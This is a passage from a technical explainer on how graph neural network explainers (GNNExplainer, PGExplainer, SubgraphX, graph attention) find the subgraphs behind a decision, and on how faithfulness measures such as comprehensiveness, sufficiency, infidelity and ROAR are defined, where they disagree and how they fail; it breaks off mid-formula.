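In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, a ranking of their importance cannot be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. If income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, for example, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another run a model that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between runs. The only way to avoid this is to declare the two features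 tied, which means that the ranking no longer orders all the features. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% showed this kind of instability.

Caraker and colleagues' result concerns a feature's overall importance to a model, not its role in one decision. They reduce reversals in the ranking to below 1% by averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models. The average may suit a researcher studying the data, but a person contesting a decision needs an explanation of the model that made it, and the average may not describe that model.

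## How do subgraph explainers find the part of a graph behind a decision?

Subgraph explainers look for a small part of a graph on which the graph neural network (GNN) still gives nearly the same output. Even a modest graph has too many subgraphs to test each one, so each explainer needs a shortcut. GNNExplainer adjusts a weight on every edge for one decision at a time, PGExplainer trains a second network to predict such weights, and SubgraphX removes nodes step by step and scores what is left. Some GNNs compute attention weights for their edges, which researchers have used as an alternative explanation.

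Molecules are a common test case, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A GNN might predict whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria. Scoring each atom separately would explain this prediction poorly, because a nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms matter here only when they are joined in a particular way. An explanation subgraph can show the whole group.

### Prediction loss plus a size penalty

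Let $\hat{y}$ be the class that the network predicts for a graph $G$, and let $S$ be a subgraph with $|S|$ edges. In its simplest form, the task is

$$\min_{S \subseteq G}\ -\log P(\hat{y} \mid S) + \lambda |S|$$

The first term, the prediction loss, is zero if the network assigns $\hat{y}$ a probability of 1 when it receives only $S$, and rises as that probability falls. The second term adds $\lambda$ for every edge in $S$. Without it, the explainer could return the whole graph.

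Suppose a graph has five edges and the network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.97. The candidate explanations are the whole graph, a triangle inside it and a path of two edges.

| Subgraph | Edges | Probability of the class | Total at $\lambda = 0.05$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 5 | 0.97 | 0.280 | 2.530 |
| Triangle | 3 | 0.95 | **0.201** | 1.551 |
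| Path | 2 | 0.60 | 0.611 | **1.511** |

The explanation is the triangle at $\lambda = 0.05$ and the path at $\lambda = 0.5$, even though the network and its decision are the same in both cases. Among these three candidates, the explanation is the whole graph when $\lambda$ is below about 0.01, the triangle when it is between about 0.01 and 0.46, and the path when it is higher.

Both answers are defensible. The triangle preserves almost all of the network's confidence, while the path preserves only the decision, assuming a threshold of 0.5. But a large $\lambda$ can also favor a meaningless explanation. If the network gives the class a probability of 0.5 when the graph has no edges, the empty subgraph has an objective value of 0.693 at any $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, this is lower, and so better, than the values for both the triangle and the path.

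#### The mutual-information form

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, stated the task in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$\max_{S}\ \mathrm{MI}(Y, S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid S)$$

$Y$ is the predicted label and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained network is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is constant. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising $H(Y \mid S)$, the network's uncertainty when it receives only the subgraph. Ying and colleagues also limited the subgraph's size.

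Entropy doesn't depend on which class the network is confident about. With two classes, the triangle's probability of 0.95 gives an entropy of 0.199. A subgraph on which the network gives the original class a probability of only 0.01 has an entropy of 0.056, so it would count as a better explanation, even though it reverses the decision. For questions about why a network predicted a particular class, Ying and colleagues therefore replace the entropy in the formula above with the prediction loss, which is 4.6 for that subgraph.

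This loss can also favour a subgraph that makes the network more confident than it was on the whole graph. If removing an edge raises the probability from 0.97 to 0.99, the loss falls. PGExplainer instead compares all the output probabilities for the subgraph with those for the whole graph, so its loss is lowest when they match, including the original 0.97.

#### Enough for the decision, or needed for it?

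The objective selects a subgraph that is enough to produce the output. But Ying and colleagues and *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which introduced PGExplainer, both motivate it by saying that an edge is important if removing it would greatly change the prediction. A subgraph can be enough for a prediction without being necessary for it, as the detector that flags either "delve" or "tapestry" showed. If a molecule has two toxic groups and either is enough for the prediction, the objective will select only one of them to save edges, even though removing that group would not change the prediction.

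### GNNExplainer

A graph with 100 edges has about $10^{30}$ subgraphs. GNNExplainer avoids searching them by allowing edges to be partly present. To explain the classification of one node, it works as follows:

1. Take the part of the graph that can affect the node. In a network with three layers, this is everything within three steps of it.
2. Give each edge a number $M_{jk}$, which a sigmoid converts to a mask value between 0 and 1. The mask value multiplies the edge's entry in the adjacency matrix, the table of which nodes are connected.
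3. Run the network on this weighted graph, compute the prediction loss and the penalties, and adjust the mask by gradient descent. Ying and colleagues repeated this 100 to 300 times for each explanation.
4. Remove the edges with low mask values and keep the connected piece that contains the node.

A second mask selects node features. GNNExplainer replaces a masked feature with a random value from the data rather than with zero. Zero may itself be informative, and setting features to zero would always make those already near zero seem unimportant. If $x$ is the original value, $z$ the random one and $F$ the mask, the network receives $z + (x - z)F$, which is $x$ when $F = 1$ and $z$ when $F = 0$.

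Each value in the mask can be read as the probability that its edge is in the subgraph, independently of the other edges. The ideal objective would average the loss over many random subgraphs, but GNNExplainer computes the loss once, on the average graph. This would give a lower bound on the ideal objective if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped) in the mask, but with neural networks it generally isn't. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their finding that the method often works anyway.

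#### From a soft mask to a subgraph

The network makes its prediction on edges that can be partly present, but the explanation people see contains only whole edges. Suppose two edges carry the same evidence and the network's score is $4(w_1 + w_2)$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their mask values. The masks (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same score and the same penalty for size. If the explainer keeps only edges with mask values above 0.6, the first mask yields a one-edge explanation and the second yields an empty one.

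GNNExplainer therefore adds an entropy penalty for each edge, which is highest when the edge's mask value is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1. This pushes the mask towards (1, 0) or (0, 1), keeping one edge and dropping the other. The mask's random starting values determine which edge is kept, so two runs can highlight different edges for the same decision.

Ying and colleagues set the size penalty to 0.005 per edge in all their experiments. In the triangle example, that penalty would favor the whole graph, whose total of 0.055 is lower than the triangle's 0.066. The size of their explanations probably depended more on the final threshold, which they chose to produce a target size. For artificial graphs, the target was the size of the known right answer, and for real ones it was 10. Someone explaining a real decision has no known answer to base the size on.

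Explanations of a single node's classification tend to be connected, because an edge with no path to the node can't affect the result. This doesn't hold when the network classifies a whole graph, as a text detector would, because it then pools information from every node. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece where an explanation ought to be connected, but this could discard a second, separate piece of evidence.

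#### Evidence against the decision

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) showed that GNNExplainer often does little more than follow the sign of each edge's gradient. An edge's best mask value is 1 if strengthening the edge always raises the score of the predicted class, and 0 if strengthening it always lowers that score.

In a one-layer linear network where four edges contribute 3, 0.1, 0 and −1 to the score, the best mask without a size penalty keeps the first two edges and drops the last. The mask doesn't show that the first edge matters thirty times as much as the second. The third edge doesn't affect the loss, so its mask value would stay where it started, but a small size penalty pulls it to 0, the same value as the edge that counted against the decision.

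In one experiment, He and colleagues trained such a network to tell whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks had a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means proportional) with a mask that kept every edge whose gradient was above a small cutoff. To recover the missing negative evidence, the researchers ran GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as the target and subtracted the second mask from the first. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.974 with the original gradients.

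The proof requires that each edge's gradient not change sign as the mask value goes from 0 to 1. On real data, most edges met this condition when networks classified single nodes. When networks classified whole graphs, almost every edge's gradient changed sign, so the simple account is less certain for graph classification.

The size penalty also interacts with the network's confidence. In the linear case, if an edge contributes $c$ to the score and the predicted class currently has probability $p$, gradient descent raises the edge's mask value only if

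$$(1 - p)\,c > \lambda$$

With $\lambda = 0.005$ and $c = 0.3$, the left side is 0.03 at $p = 0.9$, so the explainer keeps the edge. At $p = 0.99$ the left side is 0.003, so the explainer removes the edge. An edge with the same contribution can therefore be included or left out, depending on how much evidence the other edges supply.

### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer starts from nothing for every decision. Luo and colleagues wanted an explainer that could learn from many decisions and then explain new ones immediately. PGExplainer trains a small network to score each edge from the vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ that the GNN has computed for the edge's two nodes:

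$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j])$$

When the GNN classifies individual nodes, the small network also receives the vector of the node being classified, because an edge may matter for classifying one node but not another. A sigmoid turns $\omega_{ij}$ into the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation.

Training requires sample subgraphs, but a random choice between keeping and dropping an edge has no useful gradient. PGExplainer replaces the choice with a smooth approximation. It draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and gives the edge a weight of

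$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1 - \epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

For $\omega_{ij} = 1$, the edge should be present 73% of the time. With a draw of $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a temperature $\tau$ of 1, its weight is 0.40. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces the weight to 0.02, which almost removes the edge. The GNN then makes a prediction on the sampled graph, and gradient descent adjusts the small network to keep these predictions close to the original ones across all the training examples. Size and entropy penalties apply here too.

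After training, PGExplainer computes $\omega_{ij}$ once for each edge and returns the highest-ranked edges. In Luo and colleagues' tests, this was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer.

#### What a shared explainer can miss

When the GNN classifies whole graphs, PGExplainer always gives the same score to two edges whose nodes have the same vectors. If a molecule has two identical toxic groups in similar surroundings, PGExplainer will tend to highlight both, while GNNExplainer may keep only one. Highlighting both could suit a chemist who wants to see every instance of the pattern, but is less suitable for someone looking for the smallest sufficient subgraph.

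PGExplainer also treats edges as independent, so it can't represent a rule such as "keep one of these two". If two redundant edges are each kept with probability 0.5, a quarter of the samples contain neither, and the prediction fails in those samples. Training can avoid this only by raising the probability of at least one of the edges.

The node vectors come from the GNN's last layer and, like hidden states in a transformer, contain information from elsewhere in the input. A high score for an edge may therefore reflect something near its nodes. The small network that scores the edges also learns from many decisions, so it may highlight a pattern that usually goes with a class even when this particular decision depended on something else.

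PGExplainer explains only the graph's structure, not the features of its nodes. Luo and colleagues also proposed two optional penalties but left both out of their main comparison. One encourages neighbouring edges to be kept or dropped together. The other penalizes a subgraph only when it has more than $B$ edges. In the triangle example, setting $B = 3$ means that neither the triangle nor the path is penalized, so the triangle beats the path regardless of the penalty's weight. The user then has to choose $B$ instead of $\lambda$.

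### SubgraphX

The other two explainers score edges separately and then assemble a subgraph, so the edges they select may not be connected. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which considers only connected subgraphs. Instead of penalizing size, it looks for the highest-scoring subgraph within a maximum number of nodes.

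SubgraphX searches a tree whose root is the whole graph. Each branch removes one node and its edges. If this splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps the largest piece. It removes nodes until the subgraph is small enough, then returns to the root and tries another route. Yuan and colleagues used 20 such rounds.

To choose which node to remove, SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from game-playing programs. It picks the removal $a$ with the highest value of

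$$Q(a) + c\,R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

$R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph left after the removal, $Q(a)$ is the average final score of earlier rounds that made this removal, and $C(a)$ is the number of those rounds. The constant $c$ controls how much the search favours untried removals. Suppose nine rounds have passed through this point. A removal that SubgraphX has never tried, with $R = 0.4$, gets a bonus of $1.2c$, while one that it has tried five times, with $R = 0.5$, gets $0.25c$. Yuan and colleagues set $c$ to 5 or 10, so with only 20 rounds the bonus will often outweigh $Q$, which is an average of changes in probability and can't exceed 1.

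#### Scoring a subgraph

SubgraphX scores a subgraph by estimating its Shapley value. It treats the subgraph as one player and each nearby node outside it as a separate player. For a network with three layers, the nearby nodes are those within three steps of the subgraph. SubgraphX draws 100 random sets of these outside nodes and averages how much adding the subgraph to each set changes the predicted probability.

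This differs from asking whether the subgraph is enough on its own. If the network needs two groups of atoms together, a score based on preserving the output would give neither group alone any credit. Shapley values split the credit equally between them, as they did with "delve" and "tapestry". So the search can find one group, but the score doesn't show that the other is also needed.

SubgraphX keeps absent nodes in the graph but sets their features to zero, because GNNs are very sensitive to changes in structure. Using zeros is another choice of baseline. If the nodes are words and their features are word embeddings, a vector of zeros represents an unusual word rather than a missing one.

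#### What the search can miss

Each round of SubgraphX's search ends with one small subgraph, so the method chooses its explanation from at most 20 candidates. By comparison, a graph of 25 nodes has 53,130 sets of five nodes, although many aren't connected.

To save time, the search also considers only 12 nodes for removal at each step. It can start with the nodes that have the fewest connections or the most. On 50 molecules, starting with the most connected nodes took 21.5 seconds per molecule instead of 107.2, but removing the subgraphs it found changed the output less. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut may miss the best subgraph.

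SubgraphX cannot return some subgraphs, however long it searches, because it removes nodes and never single edges. It therefore keeps every edge between the nodes that remain. If the two-edge path in the earlier example runs along two sides of the triangle, the path and the triangle have the same three nodes, so SubgraphX can return only the triangle.

### Cost and randomness compared

Yuan and colleagues timed all three methods on molecules with an average of 25 atoms.

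| | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SubgraphX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per molecule | 16.2 s | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 77.8 s |
| Main source of randomness | Starting values of the mask | Training of the explainer | Sampled sets of nodes |
| Access to the GNN | Gradients | Gradients and node vectors | Outputs only |
| Connected result | Usually, for single nodes | Not guaranteed | Always |

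Including training time, PGExplainer becomes faster overall than GNNExplainer after 23 molecules, and faster than SubgraphX after five. SubgraphX is much slower without its shortcuts. It took 865 seconds per molecule without the restriction to nearby nodes, and computing the Shapley values exactly took more than 10 hours. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a 2022 survey, gives a pessimistic assessment of using SubgraphX on large graphs because the search tree grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

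A trained PGExplainer gives the same explanation for the same graph every time, whereas the other two can vary unless the user fixes the random seed. But retraining PGExplainer may produce a different explainer. Even a repeatable explanation may still change when the graph is slightly altered. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) designed edits that left the GNN's predictions unchanged but greatly altered the explanations from all three methods.

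The three original papers disagree on what a correct explanation looks like, though all used molecules from datasets called MUTAG. Ying and colleagues counted it a success when GNNExplainer highlighted a carbon ring along with nitrogen groups known to cause mutations. Luo and colleagues counted highlighting the rings as a mistake, because they are common in harmless molecules too. Yuan and colleagues later praised SubgraphX for picking out carbon rings. These judgements are based on chemistry, but a GNN might have relied on the rings whether or not they cause mutations.

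### Graph attention as an edge explanation

Graph attention networks (GATs) assign a weight to every edge without a separate explainer. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced them in *Graph Attention Networks* as GNNs that can weight a node's neighbours differently, and suggested that analysing these weights might help with interpretability.

For node $i$ and its neighbour $j$, the network first computes a score from both nodes' vectors, then applies a softmax over all of node $i$'s neighbours:

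$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a \cdot [W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

$W$ and $a$ are learned, $\|$ joins two vectors end to end, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. The set $N(i)$ includes node $i$ itself. To get the new vector for node $i$, the network averages the vectors $W h_j$ with weights $\alpha_{ij}$, then applies another non-linear function.

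Veličković and colleagues normalise over a node's neighbours to make the coefficients easy to compare between nodes. Normalising also prevents a node with 50 neighbours from receiving a total 25 times as large as a node with two. But comparing coefficients between nodes can mislead when they are used as explanations, because each coefficient is a share of what one node takes in. With two entries in $N(i)$ the average share is 0.5, and with 50 it is 0.02, so a high coefficient may only mean that a node has few neighbours. The shares must also add up to 1 even if none of the neighbours is relevant.

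#### The same ranking for every node

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that a standard GAT layer ranks neighbours in the same order whichever node is attending to them. The vector $a$ consists of two halves, $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the score is

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(a_1 \cdot W h_i + a_2 \cdot W h_j)$$

The first term is the same for all of node $i$'s neighbours, so only the second can affect their order, and it doesn't depend on $i$. LeakyReLU and softmax preserve the order.

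Suppose a node has only two neighbours, and the second term is 2 for one and 1 for the other. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 if the node's first term is 0, and 0.55 and 0.45 if it is −3. No node can give the second neighbour the larger weight. A high coefficient on an edge may therefore reflect a general property of the neighbour, although a reader would naturally take it to describe the connection between the two nodes. With several attention heads, each head has its own fixed ranking.

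Brody and colleagues fixed this by changing the order of operations. Their version, GATv2, computes $a \cdot \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(W[h_i \,\|\, h_j])$, so different nodes can rank the same neighbours differently. GATv2 solved a simple matching task perfectly, while a GAT with one head couldn't even fit the training data.

#### Which layer's coefficient?

A GAT with three layers computes three coefficients for each edge in each direction. Ying et al. and Luo et al. averaged these coefficients across layers when they used attention as a baseline. Ying et al. also objected that an edge gets the same average whichever node's prediction is being explained, although it may matter for one node and not for another.

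According to *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026), the consensus is still that attention weights do not reliably provide faithful attributions. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that much of the problem comes from averaging the weights. Their method, GAtt, traces each route an edge's information can take to the node being classified. It multiplies the attention weights along each route, then adds the products.

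In their example, the edge from node 40 to node 27 reaches node 27 in two ways. It can act in the last layer, with a coefficient of 0.25. It can also act in the first layer, with a coefficient of 0.9, but node 27 then passes on only 0.25 of its own earlier state. The edge's score is

$$0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475$$

GAtt scores an edge by combining attention weights along the routes that carry information through that edge to the node being classified. Attention rollout does something similar for words in a transformer. Because GAtt's routes end at a particular node, the same edge can receive different scores for different nodes. This answers Ying and colleagues' objection that an edge's attention weight is the same for every node's prediction, even when the edge matters for only some of them.

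#### Tests of graph attention

Shin and colleagues tested both kinds of score on seven datasets of linked papers and web pages. They weakened one edge at a time by setting its attention score $e_{ij}$ to zero before the softmax, and measured how much the network's confidence in its prediction fell. The table gives the range of correlations between an edge's attribution score and this drop in confidence, over all seven datasets and networks with two or three layers.

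| Edge score | GAT | GATv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention averaged over layers | 0.05 to 0.37 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| GAtt | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Random | −0.08 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.04 |

Tracing the routes with GAtt made a large difference for standard GATs. For GATv2, averaged attention was no better than random scores, and GAtt was only a little better. GATv2 has the more flexible attention mechanism, but its weights were less informative, at least by this measure.

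The measure can misjudge how much a prediction depends on an edge. Setting an edge's score to zero hardly changes its weight if the score was already near zero, and increases its weight if the score was negative. GATv2 can produce large negative scores more easily than GAT, because GAT's LeakyReLU shrinks them just before the softmax, so the measure may be especially unreliable for GATv2.

Some of GAtt's success may also come from the shape of the graph. Edges close to the classified node lie on more routes and tend to influence it more. Adding up the coefficients without multiplying them along the routes still gave a correlation of 0.77 on a two-layer GAT for the Cora dataset, compared with 0.85 for GAtt and 0.18 for averaging. Running GAtt with equal weights for all neighbours would show how much the learned attention contributes, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform weights did for LSTMs.

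Shin and colleagues also used artificial graphs in which they knew which edges determined the labels. In one, each node's label was its distance from an "infected" node. For a three-layer GAT, GAtt ranked an edge on the true path above another edge 99.8% of the time, compared with 87.9% for averaged attention. For GATv2, the figures were 86.3% and 47.2%, so averaging did slightly worse than chance.

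GSAT, another kind of edge attention, learns how likely each edge is to be kept, and these probabilities don't have to sum to a fixed total across a node's edges. *i-WiViG* (2025) compared it with GNNExplainer on GNNs that process images. The test adds and removes parts of the graph in order of importance and takes the difference between the two results. A useful ranking should give a clearly positive difference. On photographs of scenes, GSAT scored 0.04 and GNNExplainer 0.21. GSAT's weights averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of only 0.03, so they barely distinguished between edges.

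## How is faithfulness measured, and can the measures be trusted?

To measure faithfulness, researchers usually remove or restore the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highly, run the model again, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. This gives evidence about the model, but two measures of this kind can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Removing parts of an input can also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the explanation. Readers of a faithfulness score therefore need to know which claim it tests, how the researchers removed the parts, and what score a random baseline gets.

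### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two widely used measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the text $x$, and let $R$ be the words that the explanation highlights. Then $x \setminus R$ is the text without those words, and $x_R$ is those words alone.

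$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(x_R)$$

An explanation does well when comprehensiveness is high, meaning the model lost confidence without the highlighted words, and sufficiency is low, meaning those words alone preserved most of its confidence. If an explanation scores every word, both measures need a cutoff to decide which words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues averaged over five cutoffs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

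They also tested random scores. On e-SNLI, a version of the SNLI sentence-pair dataset, average sufficiency (lower is better) was 0.389 for LIME, 0.472 for gradients, 0.487 for random scores and 0.583 for attention. Attention was worse than random scores at finding words that could support the prediction alone, although its comprehensiveness was slightly better (0.105 against 0.081). On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the model performed poorly at the task, and comprehensiveness ranged only from 0.000 to 0.028, so it hardly separated the methods.

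### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots the model's confidence as researchers remove features one by one, starting with the one ranked most important. Confidence should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and restores features in the same order, so a large area is good.

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) also removes features in the opposite order, least relevant first. If the ranking is good, the network's confidence should stay high until near the end. The paper measures the area between the two removal curves, so a ranking scores better when it places both the most and the least relevant features correctly. If researchers blank out features the same way throughout, removing the least relevant first produces the same altered inputs as insertion, in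 reverse order.

### Infidelity

All these measures depend only on the order of the attribution scores. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, also depends on their size:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \Phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $I \cdot \Phi$ is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. A lower value is better. If each word is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, deleting several words should lower the output by the sum of their scores.

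The user has to choose which input changes to try, and Yeh and colleagues proved that this choice determines which explanation scores best. The gradient scores best for tiny changes to one feature at a time, leave-one-out for deletions of one feature at a time, and Shapley values for random sets of deletions weighted as in Kernel SHAP. A comparison can therefore favour an explainer simply by using the same kind of change as that explainer.

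Checking whether the scores add up to the total change in output has a similar weakness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to make the scores add up pass automatically. A heatmap that assigned the whole total to the first word of every essay would also pass.

### Fidelity+ and fidelity-

Graph researchers use versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency under other names. If $S$ is the explanation subgraph of a graph $G$, and $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, then

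$$\text{fidelity+} = f(G) - f(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{fidelity-} = f(G) - f(S)$$

averaged over the test graphs. A good explanation has high fidelity+ and low fidelity-. Papers use these names inconsistently, and some swap them, so readers should check the formula before comparing numbers. Even where the names match, some versions measure the change in accuracy and others the change in probability, according to Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*.

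Neither measure accounts for the size of the explanation. An explanation that includes the whole graph tells a reader nothing, yet it gets ideal scores, because keeping it leaves the input unchanged and removing it leaves no evidence. The same is true of highlighting an entire text. Comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar size.

### How two measures can reverse a ranking

Suppose a detector scores a text 0.6 if it contains word A or word B, plus 0.4 if it contains word C. A text with all three words scores 1.0. One explanation ranks the words A, C, B and another ranks them C, A, B.

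Keeping only A leaves a score of 0.6 and keeping only C leaves 0.4, so the explanation with A at the top does better on sufficiency. Removing A leaves the score unchanged because B is still there, while removing C lowers it by 0.4, so the explanation with C at the top does better on comprehensiveness. Similarly, the explanation with A at the top does better on insertion, and the one with C at the top does better on deletion. The table gives the average score over the four points of each insertion and deletion curve.

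| Measure | Ranking A, C, B | Ranking C, A, B | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of the top word (lower is better) | 0.4 | 0.6 | A, C, B |
| Comprehensiveness of the top word (higher is better) | 0 | 0.4 | C, A, B |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.60 | A, C, B |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.55 | C, A, B |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness still conflict when two words are highlighted. A and C alone give the full score, but removing them leaves 0.6 because of B. A and B alone give only 0.6, but removing them leaves 0.4. So A and C score better on sufficiency, while A and B score better on comprehensiveness.

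Infidelity can even rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, depending on which words the test deletes. The Shapley values of the three words are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0.4. Infidelity is 0.06 for the Shapley values and 0 for leave-one-out if the test deletes one word at a time, but 0 and 0.36 if it deletes all three together.

### What to do when measures disagree

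In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation of the same decision as best. Their example uses only four features and a well-behaved model, in which restoring a feature never lowers the score.

Shanklin and colleagues compared eight measures and found that they differ in three respects: which altered inputs they use, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. Some measures check whether attribution scores predict changes in the output. Others check whether the output depends on the highlighted features, or whether those features are enough to support it. The researchers conclude that the measures disagree mainly because they test different claims, not because some of them measure the same thing badly. They recommend deciding what an explanation is meant to show,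 then justifying each of the three choices by how people will use the explanation.

They tried this on the US credit-refusal notices described earlier. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed choosing the reasons with a form of Shapley value. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

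Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. If either of two problems is enough for a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, but they find good grounds for comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, since the notice is supposed to explain why the applicant fell short of it. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

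This approach makes the choice of measure easier to defend, but it doesn't show that the altered inputs test the model fairly.

### When removal damages the input

Bastings and Filippova warned that deleting words may lower a model's confidence because the remaining text is unlike its training data, even if those words didn't matter. Detectors of machine-generated text could be especially vulnerable. A detector that relies on how predictable a text is would probably score broken sentences as less machine-like, whichever words were deleted.

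Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that a network can fail on altered images mainly because they are unlike those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from the ImageNet dataset with a constant value. A network that had classified 76.68% of the intact photographs correctly classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. But new networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there.

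A random baseline is a partial safeguard because random removal damages the input too, but deleting ten scattered words may disrupt a text more than deleting one ten-word phrase. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that explainers can also remove different amounts of information in the same test, and adjusts the scores for the loss expected from each explainer's removals.

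Someone who wants good scores can exploit differences between the inputs used in the test. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a model wrapper that uses a detector to tell these inputs apart. On a dataset of questions about clinical trials, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 on the task stayed at 58.2. LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.66, so its advantage over random explanations almost disappeared. An auditor should therefore be wary of a high score from a vendor that knew the test in advance.

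### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the pixels ranked most important from every training and test image, trains new networks on what is left, and measures their accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should drop sharply. Basic gradient rankings did no better than random ones, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient estimates, did much better.

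ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each. The test also examines the retrained networks rather than the model that produced the decision. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. If a detector used only word A and ignored an equally informative word B, a new detector trained on texts without A would learn to use B, and A would look unimportant.

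One of Hooker and colleagues' demonstrations has this problem. They created data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer, and tested a ranking that put the other 12 first. Without retraining, removing those 12 quickly reduced accuracy, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features. Hooker and colleagues took this as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a linear model fitted to such data gives weight to the 12 uninformative features to cancel that noise. The original model did depend on them, so the test without retraining was arguably more faithful.

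Retraining also introduces distortions. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) observes that a new network can pick up clues from the positions of the missing pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps in both ROAR and a related measure, ROAD.

### Replacing parts with something plausible

Another remedy is to replace the removed parts with content that keeps the input realistic, but the results then depend on the replacement. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which the ranking of six explainers on deletion and insertion changed with the replacement value, and calls these measures unreliable in their current state. In Jia and colleagues' test on wafer maps, the order of the networks also reversed between blurring and blanking.

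A realistic replacement can also restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. If the test removes "tapestry" from "complex tapestry", a language model may well suggest "tapestry" again, and the word will then seem not to matter. Yeh and colleagues noticed a similar problem in images, where the surrounding pixels reveal most of what a single missing pixel contained, so they removed whole squares of pixels instead.

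Using a language model to fill the gaps creates a further problem for detectors of machine-written text. It adds machine-written words, which could raise the score that should fall if the explanation is faithful.

### Removing less of a graph

Graph explanations are often tiny, which makes the problem worse. In the MUTAG molecules that Zheng and colleagues used, the group of atoms responsible for mutations has only two edges. Computing Fidelity- therefore requires the network to classify a fragment far smaller than any molecule in its training data.

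Zheng and colleagues keep the graph closer to normal by removing only a random share of the edges. Let $E_\alpha(H)$ be a random selection from the edges of $H$, in which each edge has probability $\alpha$ of being included. The corrected measures are

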